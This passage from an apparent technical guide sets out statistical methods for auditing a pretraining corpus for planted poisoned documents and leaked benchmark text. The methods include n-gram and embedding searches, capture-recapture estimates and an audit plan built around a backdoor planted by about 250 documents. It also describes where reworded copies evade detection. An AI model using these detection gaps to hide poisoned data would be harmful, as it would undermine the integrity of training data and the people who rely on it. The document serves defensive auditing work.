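|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 400 | 400 | 30 | 30 |
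| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 20 |
| Below 0.4 | About a billion | 2,000 | 0 | Between 0 and 1.5 million |

The check found 200 of an estimated 250 planted documents with scores of at least 0.4, a sensitivity of 80%. Of the estimated 50 it missed, 20 are extrapolated from only two documents. That 20 could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 72, so the sensitivity is between about 66% and 86%. The labels provide almost no information about planted documents that score below 0.4, which would include thoroughly reworded copies.

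*Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) reports a similar search by rank. The researchers looked for pairs of photographs in HAM10000, a collection of skin images, that showed the same lesion but were recorded as different lesions. They examined the 1,000 most similar pairs in batches of 100 and found 18 such errors, all among the top 500. Finding none in the next 500 is a good reason to stop near rank 1,000, but the similarity measure may have ranked other pairs of the same lesion much lower.

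### Comparing two checks

Ecologists estimate the number of animals in a population by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then catching a second group. If a fifth of the second group have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population. An auditor can do the same with two checks, after a reviewer has removed the false flags:

estimated total = (found by the first check × found by the second) ÷ found by both.

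This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. *A new integrated likelihood for estimating population size in dependent dual-record system* (2019) sets out the usual assumptions. The population must not change between the two counts, every member must have the same chance of appearing in a given list, and appearing in one list must not affect the chance of appearing in the other. Running both checks on the same copy of the corpus satisfies the first assumption, but the other two are doubtful for text.

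Suppose that 150 of the running example's 250 planted documents are near copies and 100 are reworded, and that an n-gram check finds 80% of the near copies and 10% of the reworded ones. The table compares two checks that could be used alongside it, assuming that the checks are independent within each type of document.

| Second check | Found by the first | Found by the second | Found by both | Estimated total |
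|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another n-gram check with the same sensitivities | 130 | 130 | 97 | 174 |
| A check that finds half of each type | 130 | 125 | 65 | 250 |

In the first row, the two checks together find 163 documents and miss 87, but the estimate implies that they missed only 11. Both checks find the easy documents and miss the hard ones, so their results overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimated total too low. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) notes the same underestimate in public health and demography, where two lists tend to include the same people.

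The second row gives the correct total even though the first check is still more likely to find near copies. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) gives the general rule that differences in how easy members are to find cause no bias if they affect only one of two otherwise independent lists. It also discusses models for three or more lists that can allow for some dependence. With only two checks, the auditor can't tell from the counts whether they are independent.

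An n-gram check pairs best with a check that works differently. *Optimsyn* (2026) describes a decontamination toolkit with both a 5-gram search and an embedding search. These two probably aren't independent, because both should find verbatim copies easily, and both may miss a short comment in a long page if they compare whole documents. An auditor should therefore usually treat the estimated total as a lower limit.

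False flags make the estimate too high. If the auditor left 1,000 of them in the first list in the second row, and the other check flagged none of those documents, the estimate would rise from 250 to about 2,170. The method also needs enough planted records for a useful comparison. A 1.2% sample of the running example would contain about three, which is too few.

### An audit plan for the running example

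Suppose the auditor has caught one poisoned page and extracted a distinctive 100-word passage from it, and can scan all one billion documents. The plan has one version for verbatim copies of the passage and another for reworded copies.

| Part of the plan | Verbatim copies | Reworded copies |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Leave fewer than 100 of 250 planted documents | The same |
| Reference text | The 100-word passage, minus any n-grams that are common in an older crawl | The same |
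| n and threshold | Any shared run of 13 words, with no occurrence ceiling | Any shared run of 8 words, plus an embedding search of short passages |
| Sampling fraction | Full scan | Full scan for the 8-word runs, and a random 2.4% for the embedding search |
| Seeds | 59 exact copies, each in a different page | 300 separate rewordings, each in a different page |
| Clean calibration set | 12 million documents from an older crawl | The same |
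| Review load | Up to 500 documents, or about 8 hours | Up to 2,900 documents, or about 48 hours |

The goal comes from the 250-document experiment, in which 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant the backdoor. A different kind of poison might call for a different goal.

If the calibration set produces no false flags, the false-flag rate is probably below 2.5 in 10 million. The full scan would then raise at most about 250 false flags, in addition to up to 250 true ones. For the embedding search, the auditor sets the similarity threshold to flag one clean document in 10,000, which gives 2,400 flags in a sample of 24 million. If the search catches half of the reworded copies it reads, a 2.4% sample is enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 250 planted copies. The auditor uses the seeds to test whether the search catches half.

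If the check for verbatim copies finds all 59 seeds and no planted documents, the auditor can claim: "We searched every document for runs of 13 words from the known passage and found none. With 95% confidence, the search would detect at least 95% of exact copies placed like our test copies." If the check finds 240 planted documents instead, it probably missed no more than about 240 × 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 13, well under the target of 100.

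Kim and colleagues write that a model can't have memorised its test items if its training data contains no benchmark overlap, but their scan supports this only for copies that kept a run of 13 words.

The claim an auditor can make about reworded copies depends on how the attacker reworded them. Suppose the 8-word search finds 258 of the 300 seeds, or 86%, with a lower limit of 82%. If the attacker reworded each document separately and the scan finds 215, about 35 probably remain, or 47 if the search's true detection rate is at the lower limit. Either number meets the goal. But if the attacker posted a single rewording 250 times, the scan has only about an 86% chance of detecting it, even though it covers the whole corpus.

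The embedding search can raise that figure, but both methods may miss the same rewording. The auditor can estimate how often this happens by counting the seeds that both miss, without assuming that the methods fail independently. If both miss 20 of the 300 seeds, the best estimate is that neither would recognise a given rewording 7% of the time. This estimate doesn't include the chance that the embedding search's 2.4% sample contains no copies. The sample is very likely to contain at least one if there are 250 copies in the corpus, but not if there are only a few.

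An auditor with access to only part of the corpus can use the first version to detect contamination. If the check's sensitivity is 95%, running it on a random sample of 12.5 million documents has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 250 copies, but checking only that sample can't remove most of them.

Searching for a leaked benchmark instead of one passage mainly gives the auditor more documents to review. True leaks add to the 1,000 to 3,000 false flags that the decon scans described earlier would suggest. *QVAC Genesis III* reports 313 contaminated documents among the 39.1 million in another dataset, Cosmopedia-v2, or about 8,000 per billion. A looser rule could make review impractical. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) flagged any document that shared 10 consecutive units with a benchmark, and in the worst case this caught 5,991 of 10.5 million machine-written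 documents. At that rate, the auditor would have about 568,000 documents to read, which would take nearly 9,500 hours.

The claim for reworded copies also applies only to rewordings like those in the seeds. To make a claim about Arabic versions of the passage, an auditor needs Arabic seeds and probably an embedding model that handles both languages.
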